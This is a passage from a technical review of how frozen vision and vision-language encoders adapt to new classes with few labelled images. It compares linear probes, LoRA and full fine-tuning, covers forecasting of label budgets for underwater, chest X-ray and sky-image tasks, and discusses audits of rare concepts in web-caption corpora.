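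Most of the probe's disadvantage disappears if its head starts from the class names. Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, set the starting weights *w_c* for each class to *t_c*, the list of numbers that CLIP's text encoder produces for its name. They rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step and trained on 20 randomly cropped, zoomed or flipped versions of each photo. With a small version of CLIP, they got these average accuracies (%) over 11 datasets:

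| Images per class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head starts from random weights | – | 30.4 | 41.9 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 67.5 |
| Head starts from class names | 57.7 | 61.3 | 64.9 | 68.0 | 71.4 | 74.4 |

The two rows differ only in their starting weights. Starting from random weights lowers accuracy by 31 points with one image per class and by 7 points with 16.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also tried holding the head near its starting point, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

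*Σ_c λ_c ‖t_c − w_c‖²*.

The strength *λ_c* is the average probability that zero-shot CLIP assigns to the correct answer on the new images of class *c*, so the penalty is strong for classes that CLIP already recognises from their names and weak for the others. It raised accuracy by 1.5 points with one image per class and by 0.2 points with 16.

A linear probe that starts with a random head takes only its features from the base model, so any faults in how it weighs them come from the new images. If the head starts from class names instead, the span argument applies to it too. In directions that the new images' features don't span, the head keeps the associations that CLIP learned from captions, apart from the rescaling. With 16 images for each of 20 classes and 768 features, those are more than half of the directions.

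### Encoders and multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Frozen features have improved a great deal since CLIP. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders using four images per class on 12 datasets, which range from pets, birds and aircraft to textures, satellite photos and traffic signs. Linear probes averaged 58.6% accuracy on the original DINO from 2021, 60.7% on DINOv2 and 76.7% on a mid-sized DINOv3. They averaged 67.1% on the original CLIP and 75.9% on DFN, a later model of the same type trained on better-filtered data. With the same four images per class, the self-supervised DINOv3 was therefore about as accurate as a strong caption-trained encoder.

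With four images per class, DINOv3's accuracy ranges from 99.5% on flowers to 53.1% on traffic signs. A newer encoder isn't always better, since the original DINO reached 81.6% on satellite photos and DINOv3 reached 77.2%.

Class names still add information that four images per class lack. On these datasets, DFN averaged 69.2% with class names alone, and a linear probe trained on its features from the four images averaged 75.5%. A method that adds both sets of scores reached 81.5%. Which source is better depends on the subject. Class names gave 87.2% on food dishes, compared with 77.0% for the four images, but only 28.1% on traffic signs, compared with 65.9% for the images.

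Large multimodal models, which feed an image encoder's output into a language model, can use a few labelled images that a user puts in the prompt. De Senneville and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this worked less well as the number of images and classes in the prompt grew. Such models can also classify images less accurately than the encoders inside them. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion weights, contains an encoder pretrained as DFN. When choosing among ten classes, the whole model was right 76.1% of the time, and DFN alone was right 84.7% of the time.

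The language model holds better features than its answers suggest. It has 784 attention heads, which are small units (unrelated to the classification head) that each combine information from the image and the text. De Senneville and colleagues gave the model each labelled image with a question such as "What breed is that dog?" and recorded every unit's output. For each unit, they treated a class as a bell-shaped cloud around the average output for its four images, with the same spread for all classes. They scored each unit by the probability these clouds gave to the correct labels, then averaged the predictions of the best 20 units. This method reached an average accuracy of 82.4% over the 12 datasets without changing any of the model's weights, and it beat every image-only encoder on nine of them.

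A linear probe on the model's final output averaged 75.6% accuracy when the question was "What object is in the image?" and 79.9% when it asked about the specific subject. An ordinary image encoder produces the same features for a photo whatever the task, but here the user can change them by changing the question. This can't restore detail lost in the image encoder, because the language model receives only the encoder's output. The method also needs the model's internal values, so it doesn't work on models that companies offer only as an online service. Qwen2-VL is small by the standards of late 2026, and larger models may well do better when asked directly.

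With a few dozen images in total, it is hard to tell which encoder is best. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) compared encoders of equal size on 37 photos of emeralds that a gemologist had sorted into three grades of clarity. They trained a head on 36 stones, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every stone. The average ROC-AUC of a logistic regression was 0.768 for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet labels, 0.735 for SigLIP 2 and 0.625 for DINOv3. When they shuffled the grades at random 1,000 times, 7.9% of the shuffles gave a score at least as high as DINOv3's, so its score could be luck.

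The best of these logistic regressions graded only 22 of the 37 stones correctly, while always choosing the most common grade would have got 21 right. As a check, Hackett and colleagues replaced the features with random numbers, and a classifier built from decision trees got 25 right, as many as any classifier got using features from a real encoder. They also used image-editing software to draw dark flaws into photos of the 21 clear stones. The SigLIP 2 probe changed its grade for eight of them and the DINOv3 probe for one. SigLIP 2 features may therefore carry more information about flaws, but the encoders differed in both pretraining data and training method, and 37 stones are too few to generalise from.

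### How much of the network to train

In theory, full fine-tuning distorts the features of images that the new ones don't cover. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, found a similar effect on classes with few images. They adapted CLIP to ImageNet-LT, which has between 5 and 1,280 training images per class, and to Places-LT, a set of scenes with between 5 and 4,980. The test sets have equal numbers of images for every class. Each method started from a head built from class names and used a loss that compensates for the imbalance. The accuracies (%) for the common and the rare classes were:

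| Dataset and training images per class | Zero-shot | Head only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, over 100 | 69.0 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-LT, under 20 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 73.9 | 51.9 |
| Places-LT, over 100 | 37.5 | 49.3 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| Places-LT, under 20 | 45.9 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 35.0 |

Full fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than LoRA on common classes and far less accurate on rare ones. On the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, it scored 15 points below CLIP without fine-tuning, so training on the new images had made the model lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

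Shi and colleagues traced the damage by comparing each image's features with the average for its class. Full fine-tuning separated the classes very well, but for rare classes it moved the features of the few training images away from those of the test images. The loss makes this worse because it adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score during training, which removes the bias towards common classes only if a class's training and test images have similar features. Full fine-tuning breaks that assumption for rare classes, so the model favours the common ones.

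The number of trained weights seems to matter more than how they are chosen. Shi and colleagues picked a small fraction of CLIP's weights arbitrarily, trained only those, and got 77.7% overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT, compared with 77.9% for LoRA. Accuracy was highest when they trained between 0.1% and 2% of the weights, and it fell as the share grew, even when they searched for the best step size each time.

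The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning can be much larger. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, adapted three sizes of DINOv3 to find altered pixels in photos. They trained on 5,123 images from one collection and measured pixel-level F1 on five benchmarks. On the large model, LoRA averaged 0.774 and full fine-tuning 0.681. On the two smaller models, LoRA averaged 0.613 and 0.502, while full fine-tuning averaged only 0.110 and 0.221. With more than ten times as many training images, drawn from several collections, the large model scored 0.847 with LoRA and 0.826 with full fine-tuning.

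The training settings may partly explain the collapse. Yu and colleagues give a single step size for all their runs, but full fine-tuning is sensitive to step size, and Shi and colleagues had to search for a suitable value. LoRA also had trouble, scoring 0.350 at rank 32 and 0.613 at rank 64 on the mid-sized model. Kolesnikov and colleagues got good results from updating all 928 million weights of BiT on ten images per class, using short training and a carefully chosen step size. Finding altered pixels also differs from naming objects because the clues are faint local irregularities, and a model trained on images from one source learns that source's particular irregularities.

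These experiments favour LoRA or a head built from class names when classes have fewer than about 20 images, and they show little difference between methods above 100. Even with few images, the best versions of each method can perform similarly. With eight ImageNet images per class and a mid-sized CLIP, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues report 71.8% accuracy for their penalised head, compared with 71.5% for the best full fine-tuning method and 69.9% for plain full fine-tuning.

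### Extra images, familiar classes and averages

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the step size and the length of training. People usually choose them by testing several values on separate labelled images, called validation images. But someone with only *K* labelled images per class has none to spare.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that many "*K*-shot" results used more than *K* images per class. One group of methods used min(*K*, 4) further images per class for validation, so its one-shot results used two images per class. Several full fine-tuning methods used another *K*, doubling the total. Two popular methods, CLIP-Adapter and TIP-Adapter, apparently had their settings tuned on the large test sets. When settings chosen on one dataset were applied to another, such methods could fall as much as 21% below a simple probe whose head was built from the class names.

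Counting validation images changes the one-shot ranking. The best one-shot method that used a validation image averaged 64.7% over the 11 datasets, 3.4 points more than the simple probe trained on one image per class. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues gave the probe that second image for training, it reached 64.9%, and the penalised version reached 66.1%. At a nominal 16 images per class, or 20 with validation images included, the more complex method still led, with 77.1% against 75.1%.

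Later studies still have this problem. Yu and colleagues kept each model from the stage of training with the highest average F1 on the test sets, which favours models whose scores swing during training. De Senneville and colleagues tuned the competing methods' settings for each dataset but kept their own method's settings fixed, which if anything favours the competing methods. Anyone using such results to plan how many images to label should add validation and test images to the advertised number.

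Another reason for caution is that pretraining may already have covered the benchmark classes. Kolesnikov and colleagues removed the benchmarks' test images from their largest corpus, but its 18,291 categories very likely still include CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and trucks. If so, training on ten images per class only has to match labels to groups that the encoder already separates.

Shi and colleagues compared CLIP with a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of about 21,000 classes. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, whose classes overlap with ImageNet-21K's, the ImageNet-21K network reached 89.3% and CLIP 81.7%. On the scenes of Places-LT, CLIP was ahead with 51.5% to 48.1%. Shi and colleagues attribute the unusually high CIFAR-100 scores to the class overlap, which is also why they left the ImageNet-21K network out of their ImageNet-LT comparison.

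Pretraining without labels can also create this overlap. DINOv3's training data, for example, includes images chosen for their resemblance to those in benchmark datasets. Few-shot scores on such benchmarks therefore probably overstate the accuracy to expect on reef photographs or chest X-rays.

Full fine-tuning raised CLIP's overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 67.9% to 73.2%, but the overall figure alone doesn't show the 15-point drop on rare classes. Most few-shot tests can't reveal such a drop because they give every class the same number of images, unlike field collections such as the underwater set.

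Even per-class accuracy is too coarse to reveal a blind spot within a class. BiT's 97.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 means it misclassified 3% of the test photos, and the score would be the same whether those errors were scattered at random or nearly all involved trucks seen from behind.

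## Label budgets measured in working fields, and how to forecast them

Researchers have recently measured learning curves on images that experts have to label, such as reef photographs and chest X-rays. Some have also tried to use a small pilot set to forecast how many labelled images a team will need.

### Underwater photographs

Rost and colleagues tested eleven budgets, from 1 to 144 images per class, on the 20 underwater classes. For each budget, they picked training photos at random, fitted their linear probe on DINOv3 features, and scored it on the full test set, repeating this 100 times with new draws. They compared the results with a published one for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The underwater collection's creators had fully fine-tuned it on all 6,559 training photos and got a macro F1 of 0.889.

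| Images per class (maximum) | 1 | 5 | 13 | 34 | 55 | 144 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photos in total | 20 | 100 | 260 | 630 | 925 | 1,779 | 6,559 |
| Average macro F1 | 0.545 | 0.761 | 0.818 | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| Standard deviation across draws | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.004 | – |

The first 260 photos brought the probe to 0.818, and the next 1,519 added less than seven points. According to Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi, a trained annotator labels 50 to 100 images an hour by species. At that rate, 260 photos take three to five hours and the full training set takes 65 to 130 hours. At 144 images per class, the probe was still just behind ConvNeXt on average, though it beat ConvNeXt in 20 of the 100 draws.

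On the right-hand side of the table, the budget is only a maximum. At a budget of 144, 12 of the 20 classes, including octopuses, had run out of photos, so the later gains come from extra photos of common kinds. These help more than one might expect. When Rost and colleagues trained on a random 80% of all the photos, macro F1 averaged 0.909, although each run had only 16 octopus photos. More photos of fish and coral presumably make the head less likely to mistake them for rare classes.

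The budgets also leave out the labels used for tuning. Rost and colleagues chose the strength of the regression's penalty on large weights by trying five values on splits of the whole training set, then used the same value for every budget. A team with only 260 labelled photos couldn't tune the penalty that way, but this probably makes little difference, since the main results held up under other reasonable settings.

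An audit found that 94 of the 1,612 test photos have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, but dropping them lowered macro F1 by at most 0.06 points. Small test classes are a bigger problem. Four classes have ten test photos each, so one misclassified octopus lowers octopus recall by ten points. When Rost and colleagues resampled the test photos, the 95% interval around the best score of 0.915 ran from 0.890 to 0.937, and its lower end is just above ConvNeXt's score.

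The two models also have different starting points. DINOv3's pretraining drew on roughly 1,300 times as many images as ImageNet has, so the saving in labels rests partly on images that someone else collected. Some of the underwater photos came from online videos, so the pretraining corpus may contain a few of them. Pretraining without labels could not have taught the encoder which animal they show, but it could have improved its features for similar pictures. Rost and colleagues say they can't measure by how much.

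### Forecasting from a pilot set

A team usually wants to know its budget before it has labelled everything. The standard approach is to label a small pilot set, train on portions of it, and extend the resulting learning curve with a formula. The most common one is a power law:

*performance = a − b/n^c*.

Here *n* is the number of images per class, *a* is the ceiling that performance approaches, *b* is the gap below the ceiling at one image, and *c* sets how quickly the gap closes. Solving for *n* gives the number of images needed for a target *t*:

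*n = (b/(a − t))^(1/c)*.

Rare cases are one reason learning curves flatten so slowly. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) analyses a learner that must see each kind of situation before it can handle it. With *K* equally common kinds, the share of situations it can't yet handle after *D* examples is *e^(−D/K)*. This shrinks fast. With 100 kinds, it is below 1% after 500 examples. When some kinds are much rarer than others, the curve becomes a power law. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common kind is proportional to 1/*k²*, the share falls roughly as 1/√*D*, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The underwater collection has this kind of imbalance, with many fish and few octopuses.

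The underwater results follow such a curve closely:

*macro F1 = 0.915 − 0.37/√n*.

The formula 0.915 − 0.37/√*n* predicts a score of 0.812 at *n* = 13 images per class, against a measured 0.818. It reproduces all eleven average scores to within about 0.012. To reach 0.85, it predicts a need for (0.37/0.065)² ≈ 32 images per class, which is consistent with the measured scores of 0.836 at 21 images and 0.854 at 34.

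For a target of 0.90, the same formula asks for (0.37/0.015)² ≈ 600 images per class, and this number deserves much less trust. It lies far beyond the largest budget tested, and the target sits only 0.015 below the assumed ceiling, so a slight change in the ceiling changes the answer enormously. Other values of *a*, *b* and *c* fit the eleven scores at least as well:

| Formula for macro F1 | Largest miss | Images per class for 0.85 | Images per class for 0.90 |
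|---|---|---|---|
| 0.915 − 0.37/*n*^0.5 | 0.012 | 32 | about 600 |
| 0.908 − 0.363/*n*^0.55 | 0.004 | 28 | about 1,000 |
| 0.903 − 0.358/*n*^0.6 | 0.009 | 24 | about 2,900 |

Within the range that Rost and colleagues tested, the three formulas give nearly the same forecasts. Beyond it, their forecasts differ almost fivefold, and the data contradict all of them. Six hundred images of each kind would make 12,000 photos, but the probe reached 0.909 with about 5,250. Only fish, coral and sea anemones have at least 600 training photos. A formula in images per class doesn't work when a team keeps adding fish photos after it has run out of octopus photos.

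Published exponents vary. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) describes earlier work that often found exponents well below 0.5 and suggested that poor fits are a sign of badly tuned training. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites fits with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7. Halving the gap to the ceiling takes 2.7 times as many images with an exponent of 0.7 and ten times as many with 0.3.

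Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, measured how wrong such forecasts can be. In one test on ImageNet, a network needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Formulas fitted to its results on up to 600,000 images predicted its accuracy to within 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Where accuracy rises slowly with more data, a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a large error in the number of images needed.

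Label budgets forecast from a small pilot set can be far off. When Mahmood and colleagues fitted a power law to a tenth of ImageNet and collected the forecast number of images in one go, they got only 43% of the images they needed for some targets. An arctangent curve gave a forecast of 4.5 million images when 900,000 were enough, even though it had predicted accuracy better than the power law did.

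Their remedy is to collect images in up to five rounds, refit the curve after each, and aim slightly above the real target. They set this margin by simulating the procedure on a dataset whose full curve they already knew. With five rounds and the margin, the smallest amounts collected using the power law ranged from 1.03 to 2.03 times the minimum needed across six tasks. The simulations used thousands to a million images, and none tested a linear probe on a few hundred. But the case for several rounds is at least as strong with so few images, because small pilot sets give noisier curves.

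*How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) uses a different formula for medical images that a program selects for labelling in batches:

*A = A_max [1 − (1 − δ)^((B/b + α)^β)]*.

*B* is the total number of labels, *b* is the batch size, and *α* accounts for the images labelled at the start. If *β* is 1, every batch closes the same share *δ* of the remaining gap, and if *β* is below 1, later batches close a smaller share. The paper fits this curve to a pilot and checks whether the target is feasible before estimating the cost. If the fitted ceiling *A_max* is below the target, more labels will not reach it, and the team needs a different encoder or a different way of adapting it.

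### Chest X-rays

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, applied power-law forecasting to 21 findings in chest X-rays. They used images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection with radiologists' reports, and labels from annotations of those reports. For each finding, they froze an encoder and trained a linear head to tell X-rays with the finding from X-rays on which the same organ was normal. The training sets had 5 to 1,000 positive cases, with five negatives for each, and they repeated every run ten times with new random choices.

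One encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. The other three were pretrained on X-rays, RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 with images alone, and XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP with images paired with text. Nechaev and colleagues fitted a power law to the runs with up to about 50 positive cases and used it to forecast how many positive cases would bring the ROC-AUC to 0.90. They also measured the ROC-AUC with all the available training cases. Each cell below gives that measured score, followed by the forecast number of positive cases.

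| Finding | ResNet-50 | RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 | XrayCLIP | XraySigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring) | 0.85; 2,545 | 0.92; 104 | 0.97; 24 | 0.99; 8 |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.78; over 1 million | 0.92; 646 | 0.90; 317 | 0.93; 120 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.63; over 1 million | 0.71; over 1 million | 0.86; 4,439 | 0.86; 2,365 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.64; over 1 million | 0.58; over 1 million | 0.89; 7,071 | 0.81; 67 |
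| Broken collarbone | 0.56; over 1 million | 0.69; over 1 million | 0.74; 172,000 | 0.73; over 1 million |

For pulmonary fibrosis, the choice of encoder changes the forecast from 2,545 positive cases needed to 8. With five negatives for each of the eight positives, the training set has 48 X-rays. But if one X-ray in 200 shows fibrosis, someone has to read about 1,600 to find those eight.

Forecasts above a million should not be taken literally. With a ceiling of 1 and a gap of 0.5 at one case, reaching 0.90 takes 5^(1/*c*) cases. That is 25 for *c* = 0.5, about 3,100 for *c* = 0.2, and nearly ten million for *c* = 0.1. A huge forecast therefore means that the scores barely rose during the pilot, and it is weak evidence of what a million X-rays would achieve. The fitting procedure also required every ceiling to lie between 0.8 and 1, even for a dilated oesophagus, where the ResNet-50 head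 scored 0.45, worse than guessing.

XraySigLIP was forecast to need fewer than 100 positive cases for each of 13 findings. With all available cases, its measured ROC-AUC reached 0.90 for ten of them. It fell just short for rib fractures (0.87) and a calcified aorta (0.89), and well short for atelectasis (0.81). The atelectasis forecasts were 67 cases for XraySigLIP and 7,071 for XrayCLIP, which would have led a team to choose the wrong encoder, since XrayCLIP had the better measured score.

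Nechaev and colleagues report that the steepness of the early curve correlates strongly with the final ROC-AUC, and that the average forecast error drops quickly until the pilot has 50 to 100 positive cases. This supports using a pilot to predict the final score, but is weaker support for using one to forecast the number of cases needed, because that forecast depends on 1/*c*, which magnifies small errors in the fit.

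Some of the large numbers may come from the training method. The program cropped a random square covering 3% to 33% of each training X-ray and kept the original label. Such a crop will often miss a broken collarbone, and it may show only part of the heart, whose size a radiologist judges against the width of the chest. None of the four encoders scored above 0.86 on enlarged hearts.

A more serious problem is that the three X-ray encoders were probably pretrained on many of the test images. Nechaev and colleagues consider their comparison unbiased because none of the encoders trained on the structured labels, but they made their own random split of MIMIC-CXR and tested on a tenth of it. The model card for Microsoft's *RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2* lists 368,960 MIMIC-CXR images in its training data. According to *MAIRA-2* (2024), which introduced this version of the encoder, its developers removed only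 the images they used for their own evaluation. A random tenth of the collection therefore almost certainly overlaps heavily with the encoder's training images.

The overlap is greater for XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP. Their training pairs come from a compilation of 32 public datasets, including MIMIC-CXR, described in *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024). The compilation's developers followed the official split into training and test images, but a new random split ignores it, so the new test set can include images used in pretraining. The text in many of these pairs is the radiologist's report, and the labels in the label-budget study come from the same reports. The encoder may therefore have learned during pretraining to match a test X-ray to text that names the finding.

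The results are equally consistent with this explanation and with a benefit from specialist pretraining. ResNet-50, pretrained without X-rays, usually did worst. RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, pretrained on only the images, was usually next, and the two encoders pretrained on images and reports did best. Separating the two effects would require testing the encoders on X-rays from outside the pretraining corpora. Until someone does that, a hospital should treat eight cases of pulmonary fibrosis as a lower limit on the number it would need for its own X-rays.

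The negatives also make the task easier because they show a normal organ. A clinic's negatives include patients with other diseases of the same organ, which are harder to tell apart from the target finding.

### Clouds and organs

Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, sorted photographs of the sky into seven types. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small two-layer head on 100 to 10,000 labelled images, five times per budget. The samples kept the mix of the full training set, in which 3,003 of the 10,000 images show storm and rain clouds and only 348 show mixed skies. The test set has 9,000 images. The average scores (%) were:

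| Labelled images | 100 | 299 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,001 | 3,999 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.5 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 54.3 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Macro F1 | 55.6 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 70.0 |

A hundred labels, about 14 per class on average, gave 63.5% accuracy, and a fifth of the labels came within 1.1 points of the full set. Macro F1, which weights all classes equally, was slower to approach its final value. With 500 labels it was still 4.5 points short, compared with 2.7 points for accuracy, and it needed 1,000 labels to get within about three points. Both scores had made a similar share of their total gain at each budget, but macro F1 started lower and had more to gain, because a sample of 100 images contains only three or four mixed skies. A team that tracks only accuracy may therefore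 stop labelling too early.

More labels did not help every class. Between 1,000 and 3,999 labels, the F1 score for clear skies rose from 0.96 to 0.97, but the score for mixed skies went from 0.39 to 0.38, even though the number of mixed skies in the training set rose from about 35 to about 140. Either the frozen features do not capture what makes a sky mixed, or the category is too vague for anyone to learn reliably, and labelling another thousand pictures would not fix either problem.

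Bou Dagher and colleagues also tried *active learning*, which selects the images with the least certain predictions for labeling. With 3,999 labels, it raised accuracy only from 73.0% to 73.3%, but it raised the F1 score for mixed skies, the hardest class, from 0.38 to 0.51. The F1 score for one group of high, patchy clouds fell from 0.63 to 0.59. At 299 and 500 labels, choosing images at random gave higher accuracy.

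In other tasks, one label holds far more information than a class name. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2026), in *VoxForge*, pretrained an encoder on 235,000 three-dimensional MRI and CT scans, froze it, and trained a decoder to outline organs in CT scans. With 29 of the 293 labelled scans, it kept 97% of the Dice score (the overlap between the predicted outline and the true one) that it reached with all of them. For each labelled scan, someone had to mark the boundaries of many organs in three dimensions, so budgets counted in images can't be compared across tasks like these.

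### What sets the number

A team needs fewer new images when they are closer to the pretraining corpus. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi trained linear probes on DINOv2 features for three underwater collections, always mixing the new images with labelled fish photos from the Great Barrier Reef. On the collection with 20 underwater classes, balanced accuracy was 0.87 at five images per class and 0.90 at ten. The other two collections were corals from French Polynesia and animals in a murky Danish fjord. Average accuracy across all three was 0.73 at ten images per class, 0.79 at 20 and 0.85 at 100, so the other two must have averaged about 0.65 at ten. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi recommend 10 to 20 images per species, which suits the easiest collection better than the others.

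Pretraining on images from the same field doesn't guarantee that a model will need fewer labels. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, compared four encoders pretrained on medical scans with a network trained from scratch for each brain-MRI task. Only their own model, Neuro-JEPA, beat that network on average across the public datasets. One of the other encoders had learned from more than three times as many scans, so the pretraining method seems to have mattered more than the size of the corpus. Neuro-JEPA's advantage over the other pretrained models was largest when labels were scarce, with gains in ROC-AUC of up to 15% for multiple sclerosis and for gliosis, a form of scarring in the brain.

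How closely a class resembles others can matter more than how many training photos it has. Rost and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of the underwater collection, including 51 photos of divers and 50 of flatworms. The F1 score was 0.998 for divers and 0.819 for flatworms, which the probe labelled as sea slugs 16% of the time. There are only 13 test photos of each, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the confusion makes sense because some flatworms mimic toxic sea slugs. Across all 20 classes, the number of training photos had almost no correlation with the F1 score. A plan that gives every class the same number of labels will therefore use more than necessary on easy classes such as divers.

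An accuracy target is useful only if the team also names the measure. With five images per class on the 20 underwater classes, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi report a balanced accuracy of 0.87, while Rost and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.761. The studies differ in encoder, training images and test images, but the choice of measure alone can produce a large difference. Suppose a head recognises all ten octopuses in the test set but also labels 11 of the 538 fish as octopuses. Balanced accuracy drops by only 0.1 points, because the head still gets 98% of the fish right. But precision for octopuses falls to 10/21, which reduces their F1 score to 0.65 and lowers macro F1 by about 1.8 points. A team that wants to count octopuses should therefore plan with macro F1, the stricter measure.

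Which images are drawn matters most when label budgets are small. In the underwater study, the standard deviation across random draws was 4.8 points with one image per class and 1.7 points with 13, so two teams with 13 images per class could easily get results two or three points apart by chance.

These draws were also easier than real fieldwork, because Rost and colleagues could pick 13 octopus photos from an already sorted collection. If octopuses were as rare in a team's unsorted photos as they are in the training set, the team would need to look through about 4,300 photos to find 13, unless zero-shot predictions or a rough first classifier narrowed the search. If the 13 photos are neighbouring frames from one dive, showing the same animal in the same light, they may help training little more than a single photo would.

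## Audits of base models: what they fail to see before any adaptation

Learning curves show how many labels a team needs, but not which kinds of image the base model handled badly before adaptation. To find those, auditors take the model as released, pick a suspected weakness, and test for it with text prompts, a simple head or a search for similar images. An audit can establish that the base model has a gap, but not that the gap survives a given adaptation, because adaptation replaces the head and may also change the features.

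### Counting concepts in web captions

To measure missing coverage, auditors need to know how often something appears among hundreds of millions of unlabelled pictures. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, listed 4,029 concepts, mainly class names and nouns from 27 test datasets. They indexed the words in the captions of four public corpora, which range from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, to find every caption that mentions a concept such as "goldfish". For a name with several words, such as "tropical kingbird", they took the captions that contain all of its words. They also ran an image-tagging model over the pictures to record which concepts are visible. They counted a pair towards a concept's frequency only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture.

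The double check matters because captions often describe something other than the picture. The caption and image shared no listed concept in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M, a corpus of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, and in 36% of pairs in a corpus of Flickr photos. However, the tagging model may miss unusual things, which would make rare concepts look even rarer than they are.

Udandarao and colleagues then compared these frequencies with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models. When they averaged over concepts of similar frequency *f*, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of *f*:

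*accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f*.

Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency therefore adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If a model is right 40% of the time on concepts with 1,000 images in the corpus and 50% of the time on those with 10,000, it would need 100,000 images of a concept to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%.

Accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency in two checks. In the first, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a corpus of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy dropped a good deal, but the trend held. In the second, they used models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts, and found the same trend.

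More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the corpora. Concept frequencies correlated strongly between any two corpora (0.63 to 0.97), although developers had collected and filtered the corpora differently. Switching to another web-trained base model may therefore not avoid a gap. To test models on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 photos of the 290 rarest ones, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, in a benchmark called Let It Wag! Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the difference was smaller for larger models.

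Caption counts depend on the words people use. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for synonyms of each concept and searched the captions for all of them. A second language model then discarded matches that meant something else, such as "tiger shark" and "Tiger Woods" in a search for tigers. The researchers found the same link between frequency and accuracy. CLIP models with 60% to 80% overall accuracy on ImageNet score below 10% on more than ten of its classes, including the night snake.

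Some of these failures come from the class name. "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION captions as "cash machine", and using the more common name in the prompt made zero-shot recognition more accurate. The image encoder did not change, so that part of the gap came from the text prompts. Parashar and colleagues also used the captions to retrieve an equal number of pretraining images (500, for instance) for each class. They trained a linear head on the frozen features of those images and added it to the head built from class names. The combination beat the best earlier zero-shot method, so the frozen features must have separated some classes better than the prompts did.

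A low zero-shot score therefore does not reliably predict how well a linear probe will do, as de Senneville and colleagues also found with traffic signs.

### Does rarity cause the failures?

Rare things may also be intrinsically hard to recognise. A night snake looks much like other snakes, and it would probably be a difficult class even if the web were full of them. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, tested the cause by changing how often a model sees rare kinds of image while leaving the corpus alone. They sorted the images into 50,000 clusters by their DINOv2 features. Some clusters held more than a million images and others fewer than a thousand. In each pass through the data, they drew

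*Sᵢ = T · cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α*

images from cluster *i*, where *cᵢ* is the size of the cluster and *T* is the total number of images drawn. With *α* = 1, the draw keeps the original proportions. With *α* = 0, every cluster supplies the same number. At *α* = 0.2, the value that worked best, a cluster of a million images supplies about four times as many as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many.

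Two models were then trained on the same number of images from the same corpus. The one trained with the original proportions scored 36.2% on Let It Wag! and 66.2% on ImageNet, while the one trained with *α* = 0.2 scored 46.5% and 69.2%. Photos from small clusters were repeated, so the ten-point gain on rare concepts came from giving more weight to existing images, from which models apparently learn little in ordinary training.

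Frequency explains only part of the pattern, however. Liang and colleagues plotted ImageNet accuracy against frequency in groups of 40 classes and found that some groups of common classes fell below the trend line, for reasons they leave open. Even after rebalancing, their model was 23 points worse on the rare concepts than on ImageNet.

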